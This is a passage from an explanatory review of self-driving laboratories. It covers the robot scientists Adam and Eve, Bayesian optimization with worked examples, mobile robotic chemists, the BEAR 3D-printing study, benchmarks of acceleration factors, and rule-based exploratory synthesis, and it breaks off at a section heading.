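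Adam formed and tested 20 hypotheses about the genes for 13 enzymes. In 12 cases, its experiments supported a link for which the researchers knew of no earlier evidence. The researchers searched the literature and found that six of the other hypotheses were already well established. Adam had proposed these six only because its database was incomplete, and they served as an unplanned check on the method. One hypothesis was probably wrong, and in the last case the growth difference was too weak to count. King's 2011 article gives seven known results instead of six, perhaps because he included the last case.

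To check Adam's hypotheses by hand, the researchers purified the proteins from the three genes in the lysine example and measured whether each could carry out the reaction. All three could, but another database entry had already linked one of the genes to the enzyme. Direct tests of the enzyme therefore covered only two of the 12 new results, and the researchers wrote in the supplement only that one of those two genes "probably" encodes it. The other ten results depended on differences in growth, which are indirect evidence. The University of Cambridge (2009), where some of the researchers worked, overstated this evidence when it announced that separate manual experiments had confirmed Adam's hypotheses as new and correct. In 2011 King knew of no mistakes found in the results, but also of no outside group that had tried to reproduce them.

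### Eve and the price of testing everything

Eve, which the group commissioned in 2009, looks for compounds that might become drugs. People first have to build a test for Eve to run. Williams and colleagues replaced a yeast gene with the equivalent malaria parasite gene in one strain and the equivalent human gene in another. The gene encodes DHFR, an enzyme that cells need to grow and that some malaria drugs block. They also gave each strain a different fluorescent colour, so Eve could grow the strains together and measure them separately. A promising compound slows the growth of the strain with the parasite gene but not the one with the human gene. Each new test took about a month of one person's work and cost around $15,000. The test is still a proxy, because it measures growth in yeast and the aim is to kill parasites in a patient.

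Eve starts by testing compounds from its library of about 14,400 without choosing among them. It retests the promising ones, called hits, at several concentrations to rule out false positives. It then fits a structure-activity model, which predicts how well a compound will work from its chemical structure. Eve describes each molecule by a long list of yes-or-no features that record which short chains of atoms it contains. The model gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights to make a prediction. It also calculates the prediction's uncertainty, which is larger for molecules unlike those already tested.

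The program favours compounds with high predicted activity, high uncertainty, or both. If one compound has a predicted score of 60, give or take 5, and another has 50, give or take 20, the second may be the better choice. It could be much more active than the first, and even a poor result would improve the model. In the physical trial, Williams and colleagues started from results on 4,800 compounds and let the program choose three batches of 96 from the remaining 9,600.

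Three batches were too few to tell whether this was worth doing, so the researchers had Eve test the whole library and used the stored results to simulate thousands of rounds of selection. They judged each simulated campaign with a cost model that calculates net benefit as the money saved by leaving compounds untested, minus the value of the missed hits and the cost of the extra rounds.

Suppose the program stops after 6,000 compounds, and each of the 8,400 tests it skips would have cost $1. If it misses five hits worth $1,000 each and the extra rounds cost $1,000, the laboratory saves $2,400 compared with testing everything. If each missed hit is worth $2,000, the laboratory loses $2,600. With the researchers' own figures, selection was more economical than testing everything under most conditions, and for one malaria target the best stopping point was between a third and a half of the way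 through the library. Selection worked best when the compounds were expensive relative to the value of a hit and each round was fast. The savings also grew with the size of the library, if hits were equally common in larger libraries.

The comparison somewhat favored Eve because the alternative was to test the library in random order. The researchers expected that a chemist who tested a diverse set of compounds first would find hits sooner, but they did not try this. They also accepted that early discovery accounts for a small part of the cost of a drug, so even a large saving there would leave most of that cost. They argued that failures late in development are very hard to prevent, while full automation could make the early stages far cheaper.

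Eve made its best-known finding without using its selection method. To look for new uses for existing medicines, Williams and colleagues had Eve test all of the roughly 1,600 approved drugs in a collection they considered too small for intelligent selection, then retest the hits. One hit was TNP-470, which other researchers had investigated as a cancer drug. In a follow-up test on a purified enzyme, TNP-470 halved the activity of the version from the malaria parasite *Plasmodium vivax* at 0.16 micromolar, while the human version required more than 165 micromolar. Earlier studies had found that TNP-470 acts against a related malaria parasite, including in mice, by blocking a different enzyme. Eve identified a second target, which might make it harder for the parasite to evolve resistance.

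Later writers have treated these findings mainly as an example of what the approach can do. *The use of artificial intelligence to improve mycetoma management*, a review about another neglected tropical disease, cites Eve's repositioned drugs to argue for using AI where drug companies see little profit. Selective activity against a parasite enzyme is a reason to study a compound further, but Eve's experiments could not show whether the compound can cure malaria in people.

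### Did Adam discover anything?

When the group published Adam's results in 2009, they claimed that Adam was the first machine to independently discover new scientific knowledge. The physicists Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate, and Elihu Abrahams objected in a letter to *Science*, "Machines fall short of revolutionary science", in which they called the group "seriously mistaken about the nature of the scientific enterprise". In their reply, *Make way for robot scientists*, Byrne, Liakata and colleagues (2009) took the objection to rest on two claims: that normal science, the routine work done within accepted theories, adds little to knowledge, and that revolutionary science adds a great deal but no mechanism could automate it.

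Byrne and colleagues answered that making the first claim means dismissing most of what scientists do. This seems right, at least for biology, where working out what a gene does is an ordinary and useful result. They answered the second claim by saying that a mechanism may exist even if people fail to imagine it. They pointed to chess, in which computers improved gradually to the level of the world champion, and suggested that scientific ability also lies on a continuous scale, from Adam up to Darwin and Newton.

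The analogy with chess is weaker than they made it seem. A chess program can become the best in the world without adding a piece or changing a rule. Some of the most important scientific advances introduced things that earlier theories had no words for, and it isn't obvious that a better version of what Adam did would lead to such advances. King later wrote that chess is easier to automate than science because it is a bounded, abstract world. Still, Anderson and Abrahams were criticizing a claim that the group had not made for Adam. Byrne and colleagues agreed that nobody could yet automate revolutionary science.

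A more direct objection goes back to Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 19th century that Charles Babbage's planned computer could do only what people knew how to order it to do. On this view, Adam's findings were already implicit in the way people had set up the problem. This is partly true. With about 6,000 genes and 13 enzymes, the form "gene X encodes enzyme Y" allows about 78,000 statements, all available to Adam from the start. But nearly all of them were false, and nobody knew which were true. The similarity search reduced them to 20, and the growth experiments supplied evidence that was not in the program or its database. King prefers Alan Turing's reply to Lovelace, that teachers do not get all the credit for what their pupils discover.

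Some critics suggested that "laboratory assistant" would be a better name than "robot scientist". Sparkes and colleagues conceded that Adam did not work independently, but argued that assistants do not generally form hypotheses or decide how to test them. Still, people had already built the map of metabolism, designed the basic growth conditions and decided that the genes for orphan enzymes were worth finding.

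King, one of the researchers, called the new knowledge modest but not trivial and told reporters that it would be publishable, according to Strickland (2009) in *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*. Time magazine described it as an elementary discovery that was notable because a robot had made it. That description is fair, since Adam found some previously unknown facts using a method that people had fully worked out.

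### Hypotheses that Adam could not form

The clearest example of what Adam's vocabulary left out is its probable mistake about the gene BCY1. Adam proposed that BCY1 encodes glutaminase, an enzyme that breaks down the amino acid glutamine. The experiments seemed to support this strongly, since all 11 chemicals that should have affected the altered strain did. But biologists already had good evidence that BCY1 helps control the activity of other enzymes, and losing that control could produce the same changes in growth. Adam couldn't consider this explanation because its map contained only enzymes and the reactions they speed up, with no way to represent a gene that regulates enzymes.

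More experiments of the same kind would not have corrected the error. Adam could lower its confidence in the glutaminase hypothesis if the results contradicted it, but here they agreed with it. A biologist who read about BCY1 might have suspected regulation and designed an experiment to test for it, but Adam could not have done so until someone added a new kind of relation to its model. The researchers thought the gene might have both functions, which Adam also could not have proposed.

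Later work has enlarged the models. *Boolean Matrix Logic Programming for Active Learning of Gene Functions* uses logic to guide experiments on models that cover an organism's whole metabolism. A larger model allows many more hypotheses, but it doesn't by itself allow new kinds of hypothesis. King writes that, as of 2026, no one had solved the general problem of how a machine can change its own language and invent concepts its designers did not specify.

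### What optimization leaves out

Even with its narrow vocabulary, Adam could test hypotheses. It predicted how a strain would grow if a hypothesis was true, and a failed prediction counted against that hypothesis. The simplex in Section 2 makes no prediction about the next yield, so no result can prove it wrong, and a low yield only changes which conditions it tries next.

Researchers can also use a hypothesis to predict the results of experiments outside the campaign that produced it. Adam's results suggested that two genes, YGL202W and YJL060W, encode the same enzyme. When the researchers removed both genes from one strain by hand, the yeast could not survive, although it could survive the loss of either gene alone. This fits the idea that each gene can make up for the loss of the other. The chemist who has found that 70 °C and 20 minutes give the best yield has no comparable basis for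 predicting how a different catalyst would perform. McMullen and Jensen's program for choosing among four rate laws was closer to Adam in this respect, since researchers could use its result to predict how a much larger reactor would behave.

Eve falls between the two. Williams and colleagues describe its structure-activity models as hypotheses, and the models make predictions that can fail. But a weight in a model means only that compounds with a certain chain of atoms tend to score higher or lower. It does not show whether the chain helps the molecule fit the enzyme, get into the cell or do something else. After a failed prediction, Eve adjusts the weights and keeps searching without ruling out any particular explanation.

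This may be enough for finding a drug, because a compound can work before anyone understands how. Adam's question had no equivalent of a best compound. The program minimized the expected cost of reaching an answer, but it had no reason to prefer fast-growing yeast to slow-growing yeast, because a strain that failed to grow could be just as informative as one that thrived.

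## Search with a statistical model: Bayesian optimization and the mobile robotic chemist

Bayesian optimization uses every result from the campaign, whereas a simplex search ignores results it has discarded. The program fits a surrogate model, which predicts the outcomes of untested experiments and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. An acquisition function turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score. The program runs the experiment with the highest score, adds the result to the model and scores the candidates again. Eve chose compounds in much the same way. In *Data-driven Optimization*, Sahinidis (2026) writes that today's autonomous laboratories rely almost entirely on Bayesian optimization, which he thinks is poorly suited to many of their problems.

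### Predicting a yield from nearby experiments

The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process. It often starts with the same rough guess for every experiment in the design space. The chemist with the heated tube might guess a yield of 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, so she expects about two-thirds of the yields to lie between 40% and 60%. Each measurement then pulls the predictions for similar settings towards the measured yield and makes them more certain. The effect is weaker for less similar settings, and a formula called the kernel determines how quickly it fades.

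A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, which Gongora, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design*, write as:

k(x, x′) = α² exp(−½ Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / βᵢ²)

Here x and x′ are the settings of two experiments, and the sum runs over the variables. α is the standard deviation before any measurement, which is 10 points for the chemist. βᵢ is the length scale of variable i, roughly how far that variable can change before one yield no longer helps predict the other. Dividing k by α² gives the correlation ρ between the two yields, which is 1 for identical settings and close to 0 for distant ones.

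Suppose the chemist has measured one yield, 61% at 70 °C and 20 minutes, and the length scale for temperature is 15 °C. If she ignores measurement error, the predicted yield elsewhere is 50 + ρ × (61 − 50), with a standard deviation of 10 × √(1 − ρ²). At 80 °C and the same reaction time, ρ is 0.80, so the model predicts 58.8% with a standard deviation of 6.0 points. At 100 °C, ρ is only 0.14, so the prediction is 51.5% with a standard deviation of 9.9 points, almost the same as her original guess.

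With many measurements, the predicted mean μ and variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation) at settings x are:

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

The starting guess is m, and y is the list of measured yields. The vector k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each past experiment, and the matrix K holds the kernel values between every pair of past experiments. The standard deviation of the measurement error is s, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix inverse prevents double counting, so two experiments at nearly the same settings share their influence on the prediction.

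The error term s also protects the search from readings that are high by chance, which can mislead a simplex for many moves. If the chemist's instrument has an error of 2 points, the model predicts 60.6% at 70 °C and 20 minutes instead of the 61% she measured there, because it treats part of the high reading as measurement error.

The formula for the variance does not include the yields, so for a given kernel, the model's uncertainty depends on where the chemist has run experiments and not on what she found. A surprising result at 90 °C makes the model less certain about that region only if it leads the program to change its estimates of α, β or s. Gongora and colleagues had their program re-estimate all of these after every experiment, but limited how far the estimates could move, since a handful of results can easily produce an absurd estimate of the length scale.

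The squared exponential kernel assumes that yields change smoothly and at about the same rate throughout the design space. Suppose the product in the heated tube suddenly decomposes above 95 °C. A model that has learned a long length scale from the gentle slope between 50 and 80 °C will predict good yields at 100 °C and underestimate the uncertainty of that prediction.

### Expected improvement

The program must now decide whether to test near the best result so far or to try somewhere less familiar. A common acquisition function, expected improvement, calculates how much each candidate would raise the best yield on average, and counts any result below the current best as an improvement of zero:

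EI(x) = (μ − f\*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f\*) / σ

The best yield so far is f\*. Φ(z) is the probability that the candidate will beat it, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

After the eight runs in Section 1, the chemist's best yield was 61%, at 70 °C and 20 minutes. Suppose the model now compares two candidates. The first is close to the best point, and its predicted yield has very little uncertainty. The second is at 100 °C and 5 minutes, far from any earlier run, so its predicted yield is still near the model's starting guess.

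| | 75 °C, 20 min | 100 °C, 5 min |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted yield (μ) | 61% | 52% |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 1 point | 10 points |
| z | 0 | −0.9 |
| Chance of beating 61% | 50% | 18% |
| Average gain if it does | 0.8 points | 5.5 points |
| Expected improvement | 0.40 points | 1.00 points |

The second candidate scores higher even though its predicted yield is 9 points lower, just as Eve could choose an uncertain compound over one with a higher predicted score. Its yield will probably be poor, but a bad result wastes only one experiment, since the chemist can go back to 70 °C and 20 minutes. In her example the highest yield was at 100 °C and 5 minutes, so this program would find the peak that both the one-step rule and the simplex missed.

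The result depends heavily on the model's uncertainty estimate. If the standard deviation were 4 points instead of 10, the second candidate's expected improvement would fall to 0.02, and the program would stay near 70 °C. A model that underestimates uncertainty can therefore trap the search on a local peak.

Other acquisition functions weigh the two considerations differently. The upper confidence bound adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the predicted yield. If the multiple is 1, both candidates score 62, and any larger multiple gives the more uncertain one the higher score. Maximum variance selects the point where the model is least certain, regardless of the predicted yield. Mathematicians have proved that some of these rules eventually find the best point if the model's assumptions hold, but a laboratory may run out of time or material long before then.

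### The mobile robotic chemist

The best-known laboratory to use this method is at the University of Liverpool. In *A mobile robotic chemist*, Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) used a robot that moved freely around a laboratory to look for better photocatalysts. These materials use light to drive a reaction, which in this case produced hydrogen, a possible fuel, from water. How well a photocatalyst works depends on the other ingredients in the mixture, and their combined effects are hard to calculate in advance because the ingredients can help or hinder one another.

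The robot carried samples between stations that each did one job, such as dispensing solids, capping vials or analysing the contents. Burger and colleagues describe this as automating the researcher instead of the instruments. A flow reactor like McMullen's is built around a particular kind of experiment, so a different kind usually needs different equipment. A mobile robot can use a new instrument if someone puts it in the room and programs the robot to operate it.

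Over eight days, the robot performed 688 experiments in a design space with ten variables. If each variable could take only five values, there would be nearly 10 million possible mixtures, and testing them all at the robot's rate of 86 experiments a day would take more than 300 years. The search found mixtures six times as active as the initial formulations by increasing the ingredients that helped and removing the ones that did harm.

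The program chose experiments in batches, so it had to pick several before any of them had results. Taking the highest scores would tend to fill a batch with nearly identical mixtures, because mixtures similar to a promising one score almost as well. One general remedy is to choose the first experiment, assume it gave the predicted result, and recalculate the scores before choosing the second. This works because the uncertainty around an experiment depends on its settings, which the program already knows.

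Burger (2020) explains in his doctoral thesis, *A mobile robotic researcher*, that the researchers chose the candidate ingredients before the search. They formulated five chemical hypotheses about how to improve the catalyst and selected one or two compounds for each. Together, these compounds defined the formulation space. (There are 11 components in the thesis and ten variables in the published paper.) The researchers also chose the reaction, built the stations and made higher catalytic activity the goal of the search.

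Burger says that Bayesian optimization evaluated the hypotheses, and in a limited sense it did. If the best mixtures contain none of a compound, the idea behind adding it looks less promising. But the other ingredients may have made the compound fail, or the idea may be right and the researchers picked a poor compound to test it. The mobile robot's program only adjusted the amounts of compounds that people had chosen. Unlike Adam, it did not derive predictions from the hypotheses. It could not propose a sixth hypothesis or request a compound that nobody had loaded, and its statistical model did not explain why a successful mixture worked.

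The sixfold gain is relative to the mixture the search started from, so a poorer starting mixture would have made it larger. A chemist or a random search might also have achieved some of it. To find out how much the decision rule contributed, researchers have to run the same problem with another method of choosing experiments.

### Printed barrels and laser molecules

Gongora and colleagues made such a comparison with their Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher, or BEAR, at Boston University. Five 3D printers made plastic structures, and a robot arm carried each one to a scale and then to a machine that crushed it while recording the force. The objective was toughness, the energy a structure absorbs before it fails. The researchers also set a limit on the force a structure could transmit, because a part such as a car's crumple zone should absorb a crash without passing too much force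 to the passengers.

All the structures were "crossed barrels", which consist of two round platforms joined by hollow columns. The program could vary the number, twist, radius and wall thickness of the columns. Computer simulations predict the toughness of such structures poorly, because the columns buckle and press against each other and small printing defects affect when they break. The experiments were also noisy. When the researchers printed one design 240 times, the standard deviation of its toughness was 12.8% of the mean.

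The researchers first tested a grid of 600 designs three times each, for 1,800 tests. BEAR then ran six campaigns of 100 tests each, three with expected improvement and three with maximum variance. For each campaign, the researchers printed ten copies of the structure predicted to be best. Five of these six structures, including all three from expected improvement, were tougher than the best structure predicted from the grid, although the grid used 18 times as many tests as each campaign.

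The paper's headline figure, an almost 60-fold reduction in experiments, comes from a single further campaign, which used the printers in parallel. After 12 hours and 32 tests, its predicted best structure matched the one from the grid, which took 1,800 tests, or about 56 times as many. But the program chose those 32 tests by maximum variance and switched to expected improvement only afterward. The figure therefore reflects the benefit of spreading a few tests well and fitting a model to them more than it reflects the trade-off in the table above.

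In BEAR and the mobile robot, the program mostly adjusted amounts and dimensions, but a campaign to find materials for organic solid-state lasers had to choose among molecules. These lasers use a carbon-based material to amplify light. Researchers had tested only 10 to 20 new candidates in the previous few decades, according to the Acceleration Consortium's announcement of the *Science* paper "Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery" (2024). In two months, the Toronto-based consortium and laboratories in Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka made and tested more than 1,000 candidates out of over 150,000 possible experiments and found 21 top-performing materials.

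People had restricted the search to molecules that the laboratories' robots could assemble from a set of building blocks by a standard method. Strieth-Kalthoff and Hao made the project's software public in *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop (ACDC) Discovery of Organic Laser Materials*. It included quantum-chemistry calculations for screening candidates and a neural network that converts a molecule's structure into numbers, which let a statistical model compare molecules somewhat as it compares temperatures. The search was asynchronous, meaning that one laboratory could start its next experiment without waiting for the others. A shared planner in the cloud kept the laboratories from making the same molecule twice.

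The preprint *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters* (2023) reports that the researchers also made gram quantities of material and confirmed best-in-class light amplification in a thin-film device. The device result is stronger evidence than a good score in the search, because a molecule that performs well in screening may not do so in a device.

Alán Aspuru-Guzik, the consortium's director, had wanted to cut the time needed to bring such a material to market from 25 years to two and a half. In 2024 he put the time at six years and said that the laboratory was "not quite at 10 times faster yet". His figures imply a speedup of about four times, which depends on an estimate of how long the work would otherwise have taken. They cover the whole path to commercialization, while BEAR's factors of 18 and 56 count only tests.

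### How many experiments a loop saves

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review from the group that built BEAR, collects comparisons like these. It defines the acceleration factor as the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the loop needs. If a random search takes 60 experiments to reach a yield of 80% and the loop takes 10, the factor is 6. The factors in the review ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

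The acceleration factor depends heavily on the target result. A random search has an even chance of finding one of the top 1% of conditions within 69 experiments, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. For the top 0.1%, it needs 693 experiments. If a loop reaches the first target in 20 experiments and the second in 30, its acceleration factor is about 3.5 or 23, depending on which target the researchers report.

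The choice of baseline can matter just as much. In their conclusion, Adesiji and colleagues write that self-driving laboratories are on average six times faster than random sampling, but the median they report also includes comparisons with several other baselines. The 33 factors they list vary more when sorted by baseline than this single figure suggests.

| Reference method | Factors listed | Median | Range |
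|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
| Grid or other evenly spread design | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
| Another optimizer, or a variant of the same one | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| A person | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The groups involve different problems, so the baseline may not explain all of the difference. Still, a grid is easy to beat because researchers must fix its size in advance and the comparison usually counts every point. BEAR's grid also included three tests of each design. With one test per design, the factors of 18 and 56 would have been about 6 and 19, although a noisier grid might have predicted a worse structure, which BEAR could have matched more easily.

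The comparisons with people are too few to support a general conclusion, and one of them compared a human with a random search rather than an optimizer. Adesiji and colleagues also describe a more informative study with 50 expert chemists, which used existing data on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' knowledge gave them 15% higher yields over the first five experiments, but the optimizer made better use of the results as they accumulated and had overtaken them on average by the 15th. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

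Only 7 of the 33 factors come from comparisons that the review classes as physical experiments. The rest come from simulated campaigns on stored results or computer models. The highest factor, 100, is for Ada, a laboratory that made palladium films. Researchers simulated Ada's search on a model fitted to its experimental data, and in 100 steps it did as well as 10,000 random samples.

Adesiji and colleagues define a second measure, the enhancement factor, which is the loop's best result divided by the reference method's best result after the same number of experiments. For BEAR it was only 1.2. A loop can reach a good structure with far fewer tests and still end with one only slightly better than the reference method's, because the best design in a space may not be much better than an ordinary one. Across the studies they reviewed, the enhancement factor tended to peak at 10 to 20 experiments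 per variable, then shrink as the random search caught up. For the mobile robot's ten variables, that would mean 100 to 200 experiments, so much of its advantage over random choice may have come in the first quarter of the campaign.

Neither measure includes the work of building the loop. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that leaving out setup or human labour can raise an acceleration factor while the number of confirmed findings per unit of resources falls. The omitted work can be large. In the BEAR study, Gongora and colleagues ran more than 2,500 experiments to establish that 32 were enough. They accepted this work in order to test a new method, but a laboratory that wanted only one tough barrel would have had no reason to do it.

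### Where the method has trouble

Sahinidis accepts that Bayesian optimization makes sense when there are few variables and the results change smoothly. He says it struggles with dozens of variables, a mixture of continuous settings and discrete choices, physical constraints, noise and tight budgets, which he considers the normal conditions of materials research. In his benchmark of 42 optimization programs on 502 computer problems, Bayesian optimization solved about 9% within 2,500 evaluations. Branch-and-model, a new algorithm he presents, solved 81%. It belongs to a family of methods that divide the design space into regions and concentrate on the promising ones. SNOBFIT, which chemists were using in flow reactors in 2007, also did well.

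The difficulty with many variables comes from the kernel. Suppose two experiments differ by half a length scale in every variable. The correlation between their results is 0.78 with two variables, 0.29 with ten, and 0.002 with 50, at which point one result is almost no help in predicting the other. If only a few variables matter, the program can learn very long length scales for the rest, but it must learn them from the same limited data.

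Adesiji and colleagues found that acceleration factors tended to rise with the number of variables, which seems to contradict Sahinidis's result. But most of their comparisons were with random search, which also gets worse as variables are added, so Bayesian optimization can beat it by a wider margin and still lose to a better optimizer. Their studies also had no more than ten variables, while Sahinidis's problems had up to 300. His result is therefore a good reason to try other algorithms on large problems, but it does not undermine the savings that BEAR achieved with four variables.

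The benchmark is also weak evidence about campaigns with few experiments, because an algorithm that is ahead after 2,500 evaluations may not be ahead after 50. BEAR's main campaigns had only 100 tests each, and the mobile robot ran 688 experiments. The score also depends on how close to the true optimum a program must come, and a chemist may be happy with a yield that the benchmark would count as a failure. Sahinidis does describe a physical campaign, in which an algorithm other than Bayesian optimization adjusted six variables in the manufacture of solar cells. Comparing several algorithms on the same equipment, with the same small number of experiments, would give stronger evidence.

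One way to manage with few experiments is to start with better information than a uniform guess. In a later study of crossed barrels, BEAR's researchers gave the model results from computer simulations of how the structures deform. Adesiji and colleagues list this as a tenfold reduction in experiments compared with the same method without the simulations. The simulations were too inaccurate to replace the experiments, but the program could still use them to choose where to begin.

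Newer methods can search discrete choices, which a simplex cannot handle, together with continuous settings. *Data-science driven autonomous process optimization* describes using a robotic system to improve the conditions of a Suzuki–Miyaura coupling, a reaction that joins two carbon-based molecules. The researchers described each candidate ligand by calculated molecular features, so the program could treat ligands with similar features as neighbours. It optimized the choice of ligand and the continuous settings at the same time. The features help only if they reflect what makes a ligand work, and people still have to choose them.

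*Considerations in Pursuing Reaction Scope Generality* reports a search, almost entirely among discrete options, for conditions that would suit many different Suzuki–Miyaura couplings instead of just one. Three solvents, two bases, two temperatures and four catalysts gave 48 sets of conditions, and testing each on 11 pairs of starting materials would have taken 528 reactions. The program avoided running them all by using results from some pairs to predict results for others.

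Steep or rugged responses are harder to search. Adesiji and colleagues simulated searches for a single peak and made the peak progressively narrower. The number of experiments needed rose in proportion to the peak's steepness, and measurement noise made the narrowest peaks much harder to find. The loop's advantage over random search also grew, because random search did even worse. These simulations had only two variables and one peak, so they do not show how well the method works with dozens of competing peaks.

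Changing the surrogate model can help here. One newer method combines several Gaussian processes with different length scales, so the search does not depend on a single estimate of how quickly the results change. Adesiji and colleagues report that, on stored data from the crossed barrels and from silver nanoparticles, this method needed 40% fewer trials than standard ways of setting the length scale. Another option is a random forest, which averages many decision trees and does not assume a smooth surface. In one set of benchmarks on structural toughness, the acceleration factor was 8 with a random forest, compared with 2 and 4 for two versions of the Gaussian process, so the choice of model can matter as much as the decision to use Bayesian optimization.

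Bayesian optimization can also be extended to handle constraints and failed experiments. Chen and colleagues recommend treating a failure, such as a mixture that turns to gel and blocks a measurement, as information about which experiments are feasible. A program can fit a second model that predicts a run's chance of working, then multiply expected improvement by that chance. If the chemist's tube has a 70% chance of clogging at 100 °C and 5 minutes, that candidate's score falls from 1.00 to 0.30, and the program chooses the safer candidate, which scores 0.40. Unlike the penalty McMullen used with his simplex, this method leaves the measured yields unchanged.

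Researchers no longer have to combine several objectives into one score before a search starts. *Developing Sustainable Chemistry with AI* describes a move from scoring yield and cost together to methods that handle them separately. Ada's search for palladium films took this approach, looking for the best available trade-offs between high conductivity and a low processing temperature and leaving people to choose among them afterwards. People still had to decide beforehand that these two properties were worth measuring.

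Expected improvement accounts for only the next experiment, which may not be enough when an experiment is a chain of steps. For these problems, Chen and colleagues suggest planning methods or reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a sequence of actions by trial and error. Learning this way entirely on physical equipment is rarely practical, so they expect such programs to also use simulations and records of past experiments.

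## Rules instead of a score: mobile robots in exploratory synthesis

Simplex search and Bayesian optimization both need a number to maximize or minimize, which a chemist doing exploratory synthesis often doesn't have. She combines building blocks to find out what they make, which may be one product, several, or a mixture too complicated to sort out. If she told a program to maximize the yield of the product she expected, it would move away from conditions that made something else, even something more interesting.

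Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, argue that exploratory synthesis is poorly suited to closed-loop optimization unless there is a simple measure of novelty or importance. Andrew Cooper, whose Liverpool team also built the mobile robotic chemist of 2020, led the project. In the University of Liverpool's *AI-driven mobile robots team up to tackle chemical synthesis*, he says that deciding whether a result is interesting takes "subtle, contextual decisions" based on several sets of data. A product may be worth pursuing because it is new or because the route to it is cheap and simple, and there is no obvious way to combine these reasons into a score. His team gave the robots pass-or-fail rules instead.

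### The equipment

A commercial synthesis platform dispensed the chemicals and heated and shook the vials. It then took two samples of each reaction mixture, and mobile robots carried them to two instruments elsewhere in the laboratory. One was a mass spectrometer, usually connected to a liquid chromatograph that separates the mixture first. The spectrometer measures the mass of each charged molecule divided by its charge. The other was a benchtop nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which uses a magnetic field and radio waves to produce peaks whose positions depend on the surroundings of the hydrogen atoms in a molecule.

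The instruments have different limitations. Two molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements have the same mass, so a mass spectrometer alone may not tell them apart. NMR can often distinguish them, but the peaks from a mixture overlap, especially in a small instrument with a weak magnet.

The team left both instruments physically unmodified, so people could use them between the robots' visits. At first, each robot could carry samples to only one instrument. After the referees objected that the robots would be idle most of the time, the team showed that one robot with a new gripper could do both jobs. According to the *Peer Review File* published with the paper, a robot cost about £130,000, while the synthesis and analysis equipment cost about £1.4 million. Getting everything to work together reliably took more than a year.

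### From two verdicts to the next experiment

Chemists set the rules before each run. In the first application, the NMR rule checks whether a reaction has happened. The program adds the spectra of the two starting materials, which is roughly what the mixture would produce if nothing had reacted. It then calculates how much the measured spectrum differs from this sum, using dynamic time warping, a method that stretches and compresses one curve to align it with another. One reaction scored 23.6 and failed, while the five that passed scored between 35.8 and 110.3.

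The mass rule checks whether the expected product is present. The program calculates the product's mass from the intended reaction and looks for it among the main peaks from the chromatograph. A reaction has to pass both tests to go forward.

The program records each reaction's combined verdict as 1 or 0, and the synthesis platform multiplies that reaction's volumes for the next stage by this number. In an example from the supplementary information to *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry*, six reactions have verdicts of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, so the platform dispenses nothing for the sixth in the next stage and the other five go ahead.

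Before building on a hit, the program has the platform repeat it. In the first application, the platform used three times the volume, and the program compared the new spectrum with the first one. At this stage, a hit passes if the difference is small, because the aim is to reproduce the result.

### Three applications

| Application | First screen | Passed | Repeats | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
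| Structural diversification | 6 reactions | 5 | 5 of 5 passed | 10 reactions, 7 passed |
| Host–guest assemblies | 18 reactions | 2 | 12 of 12 passed | 12 binding tests, 3 positive |
| Photochemical synthesis | 6 catalysts and a blank | 3 | None | None |

Structural diversification means making a family of related molecules from a few common ones, as drug chemists do when looking for a better version of a compound. The platform combined three amines with two other reagents to make three ureas and three thioureas, which have a sulphur atom where ureas have oxygen. Five of the six passed, and the platform used each of them in two further reactions, one using palladium to attach a pyridine ring and the other using copper to attach the HIV drug zidovudine. The run took almost four days. Dai and colleagues report that people only restocked chemicals and consumables, but according to the supplement,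 people also occasionally had to evaporate leftover solvent by hand.

One of the seven passes was a mistake. The molecule had formed an extra ring, which left its mass unchanged. The chemists had told the program to use only the mass rule at this stage because the NMR spectra were too crowded. A chemist noticed the problem in the NMR data after purifying the product, and X-ray measurements confirmed it. A second instrument is useful for catching such errors, though the benchtop NMR might have missed this one in the unpurified mixture.

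The second application was closer to exploration. The chemists wanted to find "hosts", structures with a cavity that can hold a smaller "guest" molecule. Such structures can assemble themselves from organic molecules and metal ions, and the same ingredients may assemble in many ways. The platform tried all 18 combinations of three pyridine compounds, three amines and two metals.

The chemists worked out 110 plausible structures beforehand because they could not give the program one expected mass for each mixture. Each structure could carry different numbers of charges, which gave 1,110 mass-to-charge values to look for. With so many values, a chance match was likely, so the published rule required a structure to appear with at least two different charges. The NMR rule required about as many peaks as the starting materials had combined, but in different positions. This favoured a single symmetrical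 structure, because its repeated parts give the same peaks, while a messy mixture gives many more.

Two of the 18 mixtures passed both tests. One contained a cage with four zinc ions, and the other a helicate, in which molecular strands wind around two zinc ions. The platform made each six more times, and all 12 repeats passed. It then added a different candidate guest to each of the six cage solutions and did the same with the helicate. If certain NMR peaks moved, the program recorded the guest as bound. By this test, the cage bound cyclohexane, cyclohexanol and tert-butanol, and the helicate bound none of the guests, which fits earlier evidence that helicates have no suitable cavity. The test does not measure how strongly a guest binds.

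In the photochemical application, a robot carried sealed vials to a separate light reactor and back. The program used the mass rule and found that three of six catalysts had made the desired product. It did not choose another experiment afterwards, so this was a screen rather than a loop.

### How often the rules were right

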